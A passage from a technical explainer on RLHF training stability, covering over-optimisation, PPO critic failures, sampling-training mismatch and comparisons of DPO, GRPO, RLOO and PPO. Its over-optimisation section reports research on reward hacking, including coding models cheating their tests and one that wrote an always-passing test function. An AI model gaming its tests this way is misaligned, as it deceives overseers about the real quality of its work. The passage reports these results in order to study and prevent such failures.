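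Most teams lack the budget for dozens of runs, but a few extra ones still help. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, going from two seeds to three cut the average uncertainty by more than half, and going from three to five cut it by nearly half. After that, each extra seed helped much less. Five runs would have a good chance of revealing a failure that affects half of all seeds, but not of confirming a two-point gain.

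Extra runs do not make up for inconsistent testing. *What Broke & Why* describes a trained model that scored 16.7 points higher than its starting model when both answered directly, but 23.6 points lower when both reasoned at length first.

### What outsiders cannot check

Huang and colleagues could resolve gaps in OpenAI's paper because OpenAI had released its comparisons, its code and a trained model. But the comparisons came with little documentation. The smallest reward models' accuracy ranged from 51% on one batch of comparisons to 77% on another, and outsiders can only guess whether the annotators, the instructions or the summaries caused the difference.

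Much less is available for most commercial models. OpenAI did not release InstructGPT's comparisons or its customers' prompts. DeepSeek V4's developers released the model's weights and a paper of more than 50 pages, but Raoof and colleagues point out that only two paragraphs describe the training data. Outsiders can test a released model thoroughly without learning how much of its behaviour came from the algorithm and how much from the data.

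Outside researchers need the comparisons to check how often annotators agreed before filtering and whether test prompts also appeared in the training data. They need the instructions to tell whether annotators preferred long, cautious answers themselves or were following the company's guidance. They also need them to give the same task to people in another country and see whether their choices would produce a different model. Unless developers disclose their failed runs, readers cannot tell a reliable method from one that worked once in ten attempts.

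### A reporting checklist

1. Release the code, the software versions, the seeds and the log of every run. Say whether running the same seed again gives the same result.
2. List the settings that papers usually leave to the code: dropout, padding and end tokens, the length limit, the score for unfinished answers, the zero point of the reward, the critic's starting weights and any whitening.
3. State how many runs you started and how many failed. Show each run's result beside the average.
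4. Say which stages each seed changed. Repeating only PPO leaves out the variation from fine-tuning and the reward model.
5. Explain how you chose the model you report, and do not choose it by training reward or on the test prompts.
6. Test the old and new recipes with the same prompts, answer settings and judge. Give the judge's exact version and save its verdicts.
7. Report win rates at similar answer lengths, along with the final KL divergence and the share of answers that ended properly.
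8. Publish the annotators' instructions, how you recruited them, their agreement before filtering and the share of comparisons you discarded. If you cannot release the comparisons, release a sample or let an outside group repeat the training.
9. Give the smallest gain that your runs and prompts could reliably detect, and describe anything smaller as unresolved.

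## Why training runs collapse and how to see it coming

In some failed runs the reward drops suddenly, while in others it keeps rising as the answers get worse. Recent research has concentrated on three causes. The policy can exploit errors in the reward model (over-optimisation), PPO's critic can make bad predictions, and the program that generates the answers and the program that trains on them can compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

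### Over-optimisation

A reward model that scores common answers accurately can still be badly wrong about rare ones, and training can make the rare ones common. This example adapts one from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) to the bear story. The reference model writes a good story 49% of the time, an ordinary one 49% and a bad one 2%. People would rate these 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives 60% weight to real quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as flowery language, that only the bad story has. It therefore scores the good story 0.54, the ordinary one 0.36 and the bad one 0.64.

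The score looks trustworthy on the reference model's usual output because the good story outscores the ordinary one and the bad story rarely appears. The table shows what the ideal policy from the first section would write.

| KL coefficient β | Good story | Ordinary story | Bad story | Average score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
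| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The score rises in every row. Real quality improves at first, as good stories replace ordinary ones, then falls well below where it started.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained other reward models on its choices, and tracked the gold score while they optimised a policy against one of the others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the relationship they found for reinforcement learning:

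gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The values of a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. The gold score peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and falls back to its starting value when log d = a/b, where the KL is always about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the score peaks at a KL of 20 and the gain is gone at 148. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so 92% of the gain remains at twice the best KL. A team that checks quality regularly should have time to stop, if its reward model behaves like the ones in this experiment.

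Gao and colleagues found that a and b change smoothly with the size of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they found no explicit rule for how a and b change with the number of comparisons, which is what a team pays for. The 2024 paper found that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

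Newer reward methods show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubric scores for medical questions and tested them on a different, harder medical set. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the test score peaked at 31.2%. The training score kept rising to 72%, but the test score had fallen by step 600. On science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

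Quality can also fall from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a model on legal questions with a score that had almost no correlation with correctness. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers had more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer.

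No single KL value is safe for every reward. The logged KL at step 45 was about 0.007. If that is an average per token, it comes to about 2 for a 300-token answer, still far below the 50 and 85 of the two failed 1-billion-parameter runs in the previous section.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why the curve can take different shapes. If a reward model's only error is adding the same amount to every score, the ranking of answers stays the same and optimisation does no harm. The damage depends on whether the reward model overrates the kinds of answer that training makes more common.

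The timing is also hard to predict from a single run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when models trained on coding tasks begin to cheat their tests most of the time. The onset varied substantially between repeated runs, so one clean run is weak evidence that a recipe is safe. The initial rate of cheating was not enough to predict the onset either. A simulator that learns from a handful of smaller runs predicted the median onset for new recipes with an error of 11.3%.

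The warning sign is a rising reward model score while independent judges see no improvement in the answers. At the prices given earlier, taking 200 answers from each of five checkpoints and comparing them with the starting model's answers would cost about $8,000 with three crowd workers per pair, or $200 with an AI judge. The margin of error at each checkpoint would be about seven percentage points. An AI judge whose labels trained the reward model would share many of that model's errors, so the check needs a different judge. Answer length and the use of stock phrases often change first, and tracking them is free.

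The simplest remedy is to stop training and keep the checkpoint that did best in the independent comparison. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current answers also helps, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the benefit shrinks with each round. Raising the KL penalty can prevent useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned to write its own test function that always passed, and 49.8% of its answers combined this trick with a wrong solution. A heavier penalty suppressed the cheating, but largely because the model learned little that was useful, and its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

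### How the critic destabilises PPO

PPO makes a token more likely when the answer turns out better than the critic predicted, so the critic's errors directly affect the policy's updates. In the EasyPPO experiments, Zhou and colleagues identified two ways this goes wrong.

One cause of collapse involves answers that reach the length limit. Developers often exclude these answers from the policy's updates because their rewards are noisy, since a sound argument may have been cut off just before its conclusion. Problems start when developers also exclude them from the critic's training.

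Suppose half the answers to a prompt finish, with an average reward of 0.6, and the rest get zero. A critic trained on all the answers predicts 0.3, so a typical finished answer has an advantage of +0.3 and training makes finishing more likely. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.6, so a typical finished answer has an advantage of zero and nothing rewards the policy for finishing. If the policy then drifts towards a long-winded style in which only a fifth of answers finish, but those average 0.8, the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8 among finished answers and falls from 0.30 to 0.16 overall.

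Zhou and colleagues prove that, with an accurate critic and each whole answer treated as a single choice, this kind of filtering maximises reward among finished answers only. They saw the same thing when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Finished answers improved, but the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's updates worked best, but the reward still dropped sharply near step 160.

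The other failure comes from prompts whose rewards vary a lot. The critic learns from the gap between its prediction and the reward of each sampled answer. For a given prompt s, the average squared size of its update is proportional to

(V(s) − average reward)² + variance of the reward

Only the first term reflects a mistake by the critic. Suppose the critic's prediction is off by 0.1 on each of two prompts, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 on one and 0.5 on the other. The sums are 0.0125 and 0.26, so the noisier prompt gets about 21 times the weight, although the critic is equally wrong about both. As predictions improve, the first term shrinks and noise makes up most of the sum. Tasks with open-ended scores make this worse. When a model writes code for graphics processors, for example, one task may allow almost no speed-up and another a hundredfold one.

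EasyPPO makes three changes:

1. It leaves cut-off answers out of the policy's updates but keeps them in the critic's training.
2. It divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, estimated from 16 or 32 sampled answers.
3. It splits each batch into four for the critic. Gradient clipping, which scales down any update above a set size, then shrinks only a quarter of the batch when one extreme answer makes the update too large.

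The third change depends on the second. Without the weighting, splitting the batch turned a temporary drop in reward into a lasting collapse, because smaller batches average out less noise.

The researchers compared EasyPPO with ordinary PPO and three other variants. The table shows each method's best validation score out of 100.

| Task | PPO | Best of three other variants | EasyPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
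| Open-ended coding (FrontierCS) | 12.9 | 13.9 | 14.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 64.1 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| Search over several steps (Search-R1) | 39.5 | 42.3 | 43.2 |

EasyPPO was the only method that didn't collapse on any task, but each method was run only once per task. On the coding task, Zhou and colleagues also ran EasyPPO and its closest rival with three different starting critics each. The rival collapsed in two of its three runs and EasyPPO in none. If the two methods were equally likely to collapse, there would still be a one-in-five chance that both collapses happened to the rival. The case for EasyPPO rests more on the explanation of the failures, which the measurements of the critic support, than on the size of its gains.

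A rising share of cut-off answers is the clearest sign of the first failure. To detect the second, a team can watch the size of the critic's gradient before clipping and its explained variance, which swung sharply in the unstable coding runs. High explained variance does not prove that a run is stable. In one coding run it approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because uniformly bad answers are easy to predict.

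### When sampling and training disagree

Most developers use one program, built for speed, to generate a model's answers and another to train the model on them. Both programs load the same weights but do the calculations in different orders. Computers round after each step, so the results differ slightly. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a mathematics answer. After the words "The problem states", the most likely token in the program generating the answer was "that", while the training program gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

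Most tokens differ far less than this, but even small differences mean that training adjusts one policy using answers written by a slightly different one. The mismatch is usually worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, because a tiny difference can send a token to different sub-networks.

To measure the effect, the researchers built VeXact, a sampling program that gives exactly the same probabilities as the training program. It uses the same model code and performs every sum in a fixed order. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm with one update per batch and no clipping. With the ordinary sampling program, the training reward began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training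 reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534.

This is strong evidence of cause, because only the sampling program changed. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, which does use clipping, also collapsed with the ordinary program and stayed stable with VeXact. Two more random seeds gave the same result for this smaller model. All the experiments used mathematics problems.

### Why the average KL can miss it

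PPO and GRPO need the probability each token had when the policy generated it. If the training program recomputes these probabilities, every ratio starts at exactly 1 and the records no longer show the mismatch, even though a different program generated the tokens. In the small model's GRPO run, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the KL between successive policies stayed close to that of the healthy run.

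Averaging makes the problem even harder to see. Suppose that 20 tokens in a batch of 100,000 have log-probabilities that differ by 1, half in each direction. The signed average is zero, and even an estimator in which opposite differences can't cancel gives only about 0.0001. Those 20 tokens can still distort an update, and the distortion may not average out over time. In the collapsing run, for example, it was larger for tokens with negative advantages. It is therefore better to log the largest difference in each batch than the average alone.

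Using the probabilities recorded by the sampling program reveals the mismatch but does not remove it, because the training program still computes the update. In a short test of this method, 17.3% of token probabilities rose when their advantage was negative or fell when it was positive, compared with none under VeXact.

### Four remedies for the mismatch

**Reweighting** multiplies each token's contribution by the training program's probability divided by the sampling program's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that this weight equals

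k = p + (1 − p) · e^ε

where p is the training program's probability and ε is the disagreement between the programs, measured in log-odds. For the same disagreement of 1, a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 1.02 and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 2.5.

Exact reweighting is correct on average, but a few enormous weights can dominate an update. Yu and colleagues calculate that, on a mixture-of-experts model, exact reweighting raises the upper limit on the update's error to more than 20 times its level without correction. Most methods therefore cap the weights or discard the affected tokens. A fixed cap mainly affects improbable tokens, so Yu and colleagues use a cap that is tighter for probable ones. Their cap gave the best average score across five mathematics tests on all three models they tried. In the VeXact study, capping the weights and also discarding answers with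 a large total mismatch came close to matching the healthy run. But the researchers had that run for comparison, and most teams choose their thresholds by trial and error.

**FP16 precision** reduces the rounding itself. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range of numbers but spaces them coarsely, so the next number it can store after 1 is 1.0078. FP16 also uses 16 bits but covers a smaller range more finely, and its next number after 1 is 1.00098. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the mismatch over a whole answer was about 24 times smaller with FP16. Switching to FP16 takes a few lines of code and does not slow training, whereas the reweighting methods they tested need an extra calculation that adds about 25% to the cost of training. FP16's smaller range can cause overflow in very large models.

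**A falling learning rate** makes the updates smaller without changing the rounding. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models whose average answer jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 near step 100. The 4-billion model collapsed near step 300. The researchers use the jump as an early warning. They halve the learning rate at a regular interval, about 1.8 times the step number of the jump, until it reaches a tenth of the original. Both models then stayed stable. The 1.8 multiplier is based on only those two models. Waiting until step 250 to halve the rate only delayed the 4-billion model's collapse.

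**Matched software** such as VeXact removes the difference altogether. It is slower because its fixed order of calculation rules out some of the shortcuts that make sampling fast. A team also has to maintain it for every model design the team uses.

### Is the cause rounding or optimisation?

Qi and colleagues conclude that numerical precision is the root cause of the mismatch. In their main test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Ordinary GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the software, and then collapsed, while a basic algorithm in FP16 reached 99%.

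Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in optimisation. Their 4-billion-parameter run collapsed with FP16 much as it had with BF16. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth, with the same number format and software, kept the mismatch small. They suspect that noisy updates push the weights into regions where small rounding differences have large effects.

The two groups' results on reweighting also conflict. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, capping individual tokens' weights failed, while discarding whole answers with a large mismatch kept training stable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this capping was the only correction that prevented collapse. The groups used different models and data, and Qi and colleagues made four updates per batch while Zhang and colleagues made one, so it isn't safe to assume that either ranking of the corrections holds for other training runs.

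The main findings are compatible. The VeXact result shows that rounding differences can cause collapse when nothing else changes, and the low learning rate result shows that the same differences don't always cause it. The most likely explanation is that rounding introduces small errors, which grow when updates are large and noisy. Running matched software in the set-up where FP16 failed would be a good test of this. Until then, it is sensible to switch to FP16 first, if the model's range allows it, and then lower the learning rate if the mismatch still grows.

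### How much of this applies to RLHF

Most of the recent evidence on the critic and the mismatch comes from training with verifiable rewards, mainly in mathematics and coding. The mismatch should carry over to RLHF, because it arises between two programs before any reward is calculated. It will probably do less damage in RLHF, where answers tend to be shorter. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error in an update. This limit grows with the square of the answer's length, so it is 256 times lower for a 500-token answer than for an 8,000-token one.

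The critic's problems should carry over to RLHF systems that use PPO. A critic trained only on finished answers won't account for cut-off ones, whatever the source of the reward. Noisy prompts may matter even more, because a reward model's scores vary continuously, like the scores on EasyPPO's coding task, instead of being right or wrong. But EasyPPO's weighting needs many answers per prompt. The summarising runs described earlier used 512 posts per batch, with one summary each. At 16 summaries per post, a batch with the same number of summaries would cover only 32 posts.

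The comparison with mathematics is limited because the rewards differ. A correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct however much the policy changes, so a longer stable run usually means a better model. In RLHF, the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Fixing the critic or the mismatch can therefore prevent a collapse that would have stopped an RLHF run, letting it over-optimise further. A higher training reward after such a fix is a good sign in mathematics, but in RLHF people have to confirm that the answers have improved.

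Haque and colleagues provide some direct evidence from running full RLHF with PPO on models of 70 to 410 million parameters. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, BF16 rounding could push probability ratios above a million in the first few steps. They prevented this by using 32-bit numbers throughout PPO. They also limited extreme reward scores, skipped batches with an average ratio above 5, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced invalid numbers. With these changes, all 15 runs finished.

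They also found that PPO needs a fluent starting model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and the five largest gains all came from models with a perplexity below 20. However, three other models below that level did not improve. The preferences were also synthetic, with cut-off, shuffled or mismatched texts used as the "worse" answers. The gains were in the reward model's own score, so they may reflect over-optimisation. The researchers tested the value of their safeguards on only one model and dataset, where PPO brought no improvement.

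### Diagnosing a failing run

Similar symptoms can have different causes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classify faults from large training runs on Huawei's processors in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*. They trace falling rewards and rising KL to poor optimisation settings, a badly configured reward or too little gradient clipping. Reproducing a fault at full size is expensive, so they remove some of the sub-networks from a mixture-of-experts model and reproduce the fault on the smaller version. This cut the cost per step by a factor of up to 33 and still produced the same kinds of failure.

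A team should check the software first, because the test needs only one batch. The test is to compute the probabilities of the same answers in both programs with the same weights and look at the largest differences. The critic's records come next. Over-optimisation takes longest to check because it requires new judgements of the answers, but a team should not wait for the reward to fall before paying for them.

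| Signal | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises but the win rate in independent comparisons stalls or falls | Over-optimisation | Return to the checkpoint with the best win rate, then collect comparisons on its answers |
| Answers gain length, jargon or stock phrases without winning more comparisons | Over-optimisation of a surface feature | Compare answers of equal length, and add comparisons in which the plainer answer wins |
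| More answers reach the length limit while finished ones score better | Critic training leaves out cut-off answers | Train the critic on every answer |
| The critic's gradient spikes or its explained variance swings sharply | Prompts with noisy rewards dominate the critic's updates | Weight each prompt by the inverse of its rewards' standard deviation |
| The largest probability difference between the two programs grows while the average KL stays flat | Training–inference mismatch | Use FP16 in both programs |
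| The average answer becomes several times longer within a few steps | Conditions in which mismatch can grow | Start lowering the learning rate before the reward falls |
| The policy's gradient keeps growing as training goes on | Noise dominates the updates | Lower the learning rate or use more answers per batch |
| Probability ratios are enormous or invalid in the first steps | Rounding in BF16, especially in small models | Use 32-bit numbers for the PPO calculations |

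## Choosing a simpler algorithm than PPO

The critic and the generation of new answers throughout training use much of the computing resources PPO needs and cause many of its failures. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, so it needs neither of these, nor a reward model. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drop the critic but still use a reward model and generate new answers during training.

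The table extends the earlier calculation of PPO's memory, for models of 7 billion parameters, to the other algorithms.

| Algorithm | Models in memory | Memory | New answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic, reward model, reference model | 252 GB | Yes |
| RLOO or GRPO | Policy, reward model, reference model | 140 GB | Yes, several per prompt |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | 126 GB | None |

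### How DPO works

DPO starts from the ideal policy in the first section, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and rearrange the formula to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute, is the same for both and cancels. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of the ideal one, gives the DPO loss:

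loss = −E[log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

An answer's implied score is therefore β times the logarithm of how much more likely it has become since training began. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the bear story the annotator preferred and halved the probability of the other. The implied gap is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or 0.14, which predicts that annotators will prefer the first story 53% of the time. For that prediction to reach 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow about 22,000-fold from where it was before training.

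Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

In practice, DPO is hardly more complicated than supervised fine-tuning. In an earlier example, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour. DPO on 10,000 pairs should take about three hours, because each pair has two answers and the reference model has to process them too. At $1.75 an hour, that costs about $5.

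### What DPO gives up

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on how probable that answer is relative to the rejected one. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible answers. The reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. The loss reaches its minimum when the second answer's probability is zero, however the rest is divided between the first and third. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% therefore minimizes the loss, even though the preferred answer has fallen from 50% to 10%. PPO could not arrive at this policy, because its KL penalty would be infinite for an answer that the reference model never writes.

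Real reference models give every answer some probability, but the same thing can happen to a lesser degree. If the probability of the preferred answer falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and that of the rejected answer from 0.5 to 0.001, the loss at a β of 0.1 still improves from 0.69 to 0.49. In a small simulation, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of an answer that was missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The loss and the gap between the preferred and rejected answers both look good when this happens, so a team should also log the probability of the preferred answers.

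DPO's results also depend heavily on where the compared answers came from. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 7B model on SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons whose answers differed from the model's own. After DPO, 55% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 72%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 81%.

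They also tried iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new answers, a reward model labels them and DPO runs again. This reached 99.9% by the third round, but the answers remained much less helpful than PPO's. Iterative DPO also brings back the reward model and the sampling that DPO was meant to avoid.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives separate evidence that fresh answers matter. It compared two versions of fine-tuning on correct solutions to mathematics problems, one using solutions from the starting model and the other from the current policy. They performed similarly at first, but the version with fresh solutions was clearly better later in training, when the policy had moved further from its starting point.

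### Replacing the critic with other answers

RLOO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others, rather than with a critic's prediction. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applies RLOO to language models by treating a whole answer as a single action, so every token in it gets the same advantage.

GRPO compares each reward with the average for the whole group, including the answer itself, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. For four bear stories with an average reward of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.64, the advantages are:

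| Story | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.41 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 | −0.94 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 | −0.94 |

Both methods encourage A and B and discourage C and D. Within one group, the advantages differ only by a constant factor.

The division matters when scores are more spread out in some groups than in others. Suppose four other stories score 1.20, 1.14, 1.05 and 1.05, so that the gaps between them are a tenth as large. The RLOO advantages also shrink to a tenth, but the GRPO advantages stay the same. If the reward model can't reliably tell these stories apart, GRPO pushes the policy just as hard towards what may be noise.

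With right-or-wrong rewards, the division gives more weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. A correct answer gets an advantage of 2.6 if it is the only correct one in a group of eight, but 1 if half the group is correct. *What Broke & Why* points out that evenly split prompts are more informative.

GRPO has a second bias because it divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. If two answers are equally bad and one is twice as long, each token of the longer one receives half the penalty. A policy can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a bad answer by making the answer longer.

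Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, removes both divisions, which also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the standard deviation shrinks advantages by nearly a factor of three when one answer in eight is correct. If a team keeps the same β, the penalty will weigh about three times as much relative to the reward on those prompts.

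*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies another problem, which occurs with or without the division. The policy learns nothing from groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, so only mixed groups affect training. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the average success rate in mixed groups of eight is about 18%. The baseline is therefore too high, and correct answers to hard problems get too little credit. This should matter much less in RLHF, because a reward model rarely gives every answer in a group the same score.

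Both methods need several answers per prompt, so each batch fits fewer prompts. The *DeepSeekMath* runs used 64 answers per question. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, varied the number from 1 to 16 in PPO training and found that most of the benefit came from increasing it from 1 to 4. With 16, scores on a test of general preferences fell significantly.

### PPO against DPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, but two studies in 2024 found that PPO did better.

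Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers, PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

The differences on programming problems were much larger. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of a set of competition problems before this training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO. The model trained with ordinary DPO produced meaningless fragments of code, so its score reflects failed training and doesn't measure how well a working DPO run would have done.

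*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made a more controlled comparison. It trained Tülu 2 13B separately with DPO and PPO on the same five preference datasets and scored the models on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7. By category, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

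PPO's safety gain over DPO came almost entirely from one dataset, a collection of votes by visitors to a public chatbot site. When trained on these votes, PPO scored 79.4 on safety and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. PPO may do less damage when the comparisons are poor, but the evidence for this comes from only one dataset.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across the same five datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0, a range nine times as large as PPO's average lead over DPO. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of the gain was in mathematics.

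### PPO against methods without a critic

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the algorithms on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged each model's answers better than the reference summaries or the replies that annotators had preferred.

| | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
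| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO beat PPO by 32 points on the Llama dialogues, but the PPO model was probably trained badly, since its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with the same dialogues and a similar model, PPO beat DPO. RLOO's ten-point lead on summaries is better evidence in its favor, though a team should still compare answers of similar length before relying on it.

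Xu and colleagues' results show how much PPO depends on its settings. On introductory programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% before PPO and 18.0% after training with a basic version of PPO that used a batch size of 64. Rescaling the advantages, enlarging the batch and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised the result to 44.4%. Someone who tested only the basic version would have concluded that PPO makes models worse.

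Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO and GRPO, using the same reward models for both. In four pairs of runs, the average scores on five benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 points. Reward rose more steadily with PPO, while GRPO moved the policy further from the reference model and made its answers longer. The researchers also had to shrink negative rewards to keep GRPO stable. Most of the benchmarks tested reasoning or knowledge, so the scores wouldn't show whether people liked the longer answers.

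### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on reducing the computation needed by methods without a critic. PS-PPO (Hwang and Kim) generates whole answers but trains on only the first part of each. It picks a random cut-off for every answer and gives the tokens before it extra weight, so a token with a 25% chance of being kept counts four times when it is kept. The update is the same on average as it would be for the whole answer, but noisier. The cut-offs tend to come later when the eventual reward is still uncertain.

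PS-PPO was tested against several other methods on prompts from Anthropic's dialogues, with a learned reward model. One of these methods was DAPO, a relative of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward. The table shows average rewards over three runs.

| | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.08 | 4.71 |
| RLOO | 4.89 | 5.94 |
| GRPO | 5.29 | 6.36 |
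| Dr. GRPO | 5.61 | 6.82 |
| PS-PPO | 6.02 | 7.00 |
| DAPO | 6.18 | 7.12 |

PS-PPO came close to DAPO with much less training time and memory. In the text-generation experiments with the Llama model, it trained in 4.4 hours, compared with 11.3 for DAPO, and used at most 46 GB of memory, compared with 78. These savings are the most convincing part of the result. The scores come from a reward model, and neither people nor an independent judge checked them, so some of the improvement may be over-optimisation. The test also left out DPO and PPO with a critic.

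With eight answers per prompt, the advantages computed by RLOO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a factor of 8/7, yet their rewards differ by almost 0.9 points on the Llama model. Implementation details probably account for much of that gap, which is a reason not to read the table as a ranking of algorithms.

In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiment on candidate sets, described earlier, DPO and GRPO finished within two points of each other on both traditional and survival values when the candidate answers were deliberately different. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered far less than the choice of candidates.

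### Is credit for each token worth a critic?

Suppose a model repairing a program finds the right file early, then breaks a test near the end. RLOO and GRPO penalise every step equally, including the good ones. A well-trained critic would predict a higher reward after the model found the file and a lower one after the mistake, so PPO could encourage the first step and discourage the second. This is the main argument for keeping PPO, and it gets stronger as tasks get longer.

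Hwang and Kim's measurements support part of it. They stopped a model three quarters of the way through its solutions to mathematics problems and had it finish each one 32 times. Among solutions that had originally ended correctly, 93% had at least an 80% chance of success at that point. The last quarter therefore usually deserves little of the credit, but methods without a critic give it as much per token as the rest. PS-PPO uses fewer computing resources but doesn't correct this problem, because its update still treats all tokens alike on average.

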